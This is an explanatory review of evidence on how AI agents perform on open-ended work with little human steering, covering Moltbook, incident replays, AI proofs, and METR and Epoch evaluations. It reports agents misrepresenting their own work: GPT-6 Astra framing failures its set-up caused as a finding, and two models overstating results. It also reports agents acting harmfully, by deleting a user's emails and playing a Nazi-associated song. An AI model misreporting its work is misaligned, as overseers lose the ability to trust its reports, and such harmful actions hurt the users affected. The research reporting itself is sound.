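Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It soon became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded religions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tested how much of this came from people by measuring how regularly each account posted. Agents that run on a timer tend to post at even intervals, while human prompting tends to make the intervals irregular.

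The regularity of an account's posting is measured by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes and 11.8 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. The sensational posts came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting. Regular accounts rarely answered one another, and their rate of returned interactions was 23 times lower than in human social networks.

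A security breach that took the site offline on 31 January provided a check on the method, because owners had to log their agents in again. Accounts with people closely involved should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that the measure detects human involvement, though it will misclassify some accounts, such as an agent that responds to incoming email and so posts at irregular times without anyone prompting it.

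A Moltbook account that posts regularly may still be under human direction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners set these much more tightly than others. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that one person may control several agents and that some people imitate agents. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about autonomy, even though it is the largest of these records.

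### From one incident to a rate

A single well-documented run can prove that something is possible. Nobody specified the steps by which Opus 5.5 constructed a false price list or the café's agent recruited its staff, which supports the first section's claim about capability. These cases don't show how often agents behave this way. Incidents reach the news because they are alarming, and there is no count of the OpenClaw agents that tidied an inbox that week without deleting anything by mistake.

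Causes are just as hard to isolate afterwards. In Yue's case, the model chose the commands, the harness shortened the history, and the user had granted permission to delete. Changing any one of these might have saved the emails.

Petersson's team's partial solution is to copy a real agent's environment at a chosen moment, keep its accumulated history and simulate what follows. A listener once asked a radio station run by Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. The team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. In some trials, Gemini played the song even though its reasoning included references to the song's history and the need for care.

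Every model started from the same history, so the models are a much safer explanation for these differences than for those in the café. The rates are still rough, since a model that would play the song 11% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of refusing it in all 25 trials.

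## How agents do on open-ended work with little human steering

Work is open-ended, in the sense used here, when nobody can check quickly and automatically whether it has succeeded. Choosing a research topic is an example, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. An agent that runs a shop, by contrast, can be judged by its final bank balance. Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with a test suite or a final score, and success on those tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgment.

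### Famous problems in mathematics

The best evidence that it does carry over comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, which means a fast method for doing so almost certainly doesn't exist. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

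In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean accepted this proof too. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

There were other successes like these. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

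These answers could not have been in the models' training data, because nobody had them. Nobody had written down the steps either, so the results easily meet the first section's requirement for autonomy. But Lean makes the work much less open-ended than it looks. If a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean rejects the 999 failures without anyone having to read them. With a thousand research plans, a person would have to read them all and might still choose a bad one. People had also decided long ago that these conjectures were worth proving, and had stated them precisely.

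It is hard to tell how much of an agent's performance on open-ended work comes from the model. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes dividing that performance among the model, the harness, and outside knowledge and tools. It notes that splitting a problem into subgoals and translating claims into Lean are critical in this kind of work, and that both depend heavily on the tools provided. It also audits public reports of AI solving open problems and finds that they omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of the other factors.

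The division of labour is clearer for a result of 5 October, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain basic problems can be solved. Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Josh Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Her account covers what people did after the proof existed, but crediting the model with the whole discovery would also require knowing how many attempts had failed, what harness the model ran in and whether anyone had suggested an approach.

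### Judging evaluations, arguments and proposals

In the first half of 2026, METR, the group that measures time horizons, found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify (*Progress Report*, 2026). These projects included rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent has to conduct open-ended research and write a report.

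METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks of this kind to its time horizon measurements. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

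The two findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict, if the bar for a competent design is lower than the bar for one worth running. Faisal reads them this way, describing the newest models as promising but not yet usable. On this reading, the models improved considerably in a year but still produced nothing METR wanted.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR used only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Judgment tasks are also harder to score than coding tasks, because the standard is human judgment and people often disagree.

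*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addressed that disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred one.

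Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preference in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree in 77%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points for 92 pairs, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Its margin over guessing was a little over a third of the researchers' estimated margin. Researchers would disagree with nearly a quarter of the preferences even after all this filtering, so the preferences are an imperfect standard.

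### Work that an employer or a client would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score is the share of an employee's rubric that the model's output satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task if a person had submitted it.

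The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced one with too much information. Models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

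In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Hong and colleagues point out that a model scoring 65% may be less than two thirds of the way to doing the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones. Requiring a model to satisfy every item also makes progress look slow at first and then sudden, as in the threshold argument. A model that satisfies each of 20 items independently with a probability of 65% would satisfy all of them about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% it would do so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

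AI already meets Epoch's standard on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch has partly automated that step and removed it from the test. In February, when Epoch's Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The November result is somewhat less discouraging than it sounds, because a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will keep showing failure even as models take over more of the work.

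The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate has risen about sixfold, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

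### Research from the first idea to the final paper

Research combines checkable work, such as writing and running code, with judgment about what to try and what the results mean. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

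This comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short. The overstated write-ups are harder to excuse, because a researcher who cannot tell a weak result from a strong one will not know which idea to pursue next. GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of mistake with the token budget.

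In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Two rejections are too few to establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be hard on someone who approaches it differently. But they are also best placed to notice when a competent-looking paper has missed the point. Much as in the other tests, the agents managed the part of the work that a computer can check but failed on the part that needed an expert's approval.

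### What companies report about their own use

AI companies use agents more heavily than anyone else, and their records cover ordinary work rather than tasks designed as tests. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. About one change in eight needed no human help, which would have been remarkable in the days of Auto-GPT. The 88% figure combines steering with contributing, so it doesn't show whether people were rewriting the agents' code or only clarifying what they wanted. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, also reports that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

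In November, OpenAI published figures on the length of the tasks its models complete for its employees, and reported that the models do worse on this work than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons, which Naam estimated from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google, so the estimates would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

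Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The conclusion is that forecasters should stop relying on benchmark trends now that data from real work exist.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, two of which concern the index and Anthropic's lead. One is that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure. This is somewhat persuasive, because the comparison is between a company's measurement and a figure converted from another scale, and any error in the conversion changes the ratio. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case the results would still hold for those two.

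The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could matter a great deal. An employee may ask for something that requires a password the agent doesn't have, or for a bug fix when the bug lies in another company's software. Suppose a share *q* of tasks is impossible at every length, and that success on the rest follows METR's logistic curve. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

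(1 − *q*)/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The table shows the effect on an agent whose 50% horizon on possible tasks is 40 hours, with *β* = 0.6.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 28 hours | 75 minutes |
| 15% | 22 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 17 hours | Zero |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall by 90% and the 50% horizon by less than half, even though the agent was no worse. A much larger gap at 80% than at 50% would therefore suggest that some tasks were impossible, whereas a weakness in the agents would be the likelier explanation if the gap were similar at both rates.

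The size of the gap also depends on which humans are used for comparison. METR's task lengths are based on how long the tasks take people new to the project. If the companies' figures are based on their own employees' times, and those employees are five times as fast as outsiders, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about sevenfold. Naam's ratios are therefore too uncertain to take literally, but a gap probably remains, since OpenAI itself reports one.

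METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of this acceleration. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

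Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for the twofold figure that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, agents can make a company twice as fast without having good judgment. If agents did half of the work almost instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the whole process would take half the time, even if people still chose every question and evaluated every result. To make research ten times as fast this way, agents would have to do 90% of the work, which would probably include much of the judging.

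### Why agents do worse when judgment is needed

Too little feedback must be part of why agents struggle with open-ended work, because they rarely catch a mistake when nothing visibly breaks, as with the Stockholm café's opening hours. But the models in Epoch's training-method experiment could run experiments and measure the outcome, and they still fell far short. GPT-6 Astra also had feedback when 22% of its runs returned no answer, but it misread that feedback.

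A second possible explanation is missing context. An employee knows what colleagues have tried and what the director dislikes, but an agent usually starts without this knowledge. That could explain much of the difference between how agents do on METR's self-contained tasks and on work inside OpenAI or Google. It explains less about Epoch's chart, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow.

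Lack of context was not the obstacle in an older test of coding agents either. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a broader assessment of agents' work on open-source projects. The developers of these projects communicate in public, and METR's staff read every task description to check that none required private knowledge. If a reviewer rejected code that had passed the tests, the agent could therefore have found out what the reviewer wanted.

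Training is the explanation that best fits the whole pattern. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each run, so developers have been able to train models far more on mathematics and coding than on choosing research topics, and models do better where they have had more training. This would also explain why models can invent a new construction in a proof yet do little better than guessing when they compare two proposals. It is consistent with the second view, that an agent's ability comes mainly from its trained model.

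Direct evidence that agents are better at work that is easy to check is harder to find. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of METR's tests to test several hypotheses about why agents are much stronger on some tasks than on others, and found little or no support for any of them. The analyst attributes this mostly to the data and the method, but the result still suggests that "easy to check" may be too simple a description of what agents are good at. Most of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, so they could not reveal much about the difference between checkable work and other work.

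*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that people may be mistaking tasks that models are still bad at for tasks that are hard to check. Its author used a list of 14 requirements to judge how successive models since 2023 had tried to write the code for one experiment. The early attempts were so far from correct that the list could hardly separate better from worse, and training on it would have seemed hopeless. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the list worked well. Models may be at a similarly early stage in designing evaluations. METR's staff have little to reward when every design is useless, but they could rank a set of borderline ones.

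This argument works best for tasks whose requirements can be written down. Epoch's rubrics list such requirements, and a developer could train a model on them now. The argument is less convincing for research proposals, because experts still disagree about which proposals are better even after discussing them at length. Training on the experts' preferences would teach a model to predict those preferences, which is useful only as far as the experts are right.

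The remaining possibility is that present agents lack a component, such as LeCun's proposed world model or a way of learning continuously from experience. The failures on open-ended work are compatible with this explanation, but also with the view that the existing parts need more training. Progress over the past year favours the second explanation, because agents made of the same basic parts have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" in evaluation design and taken over one of Epoch's tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger harnesses, so better assembly may also account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.
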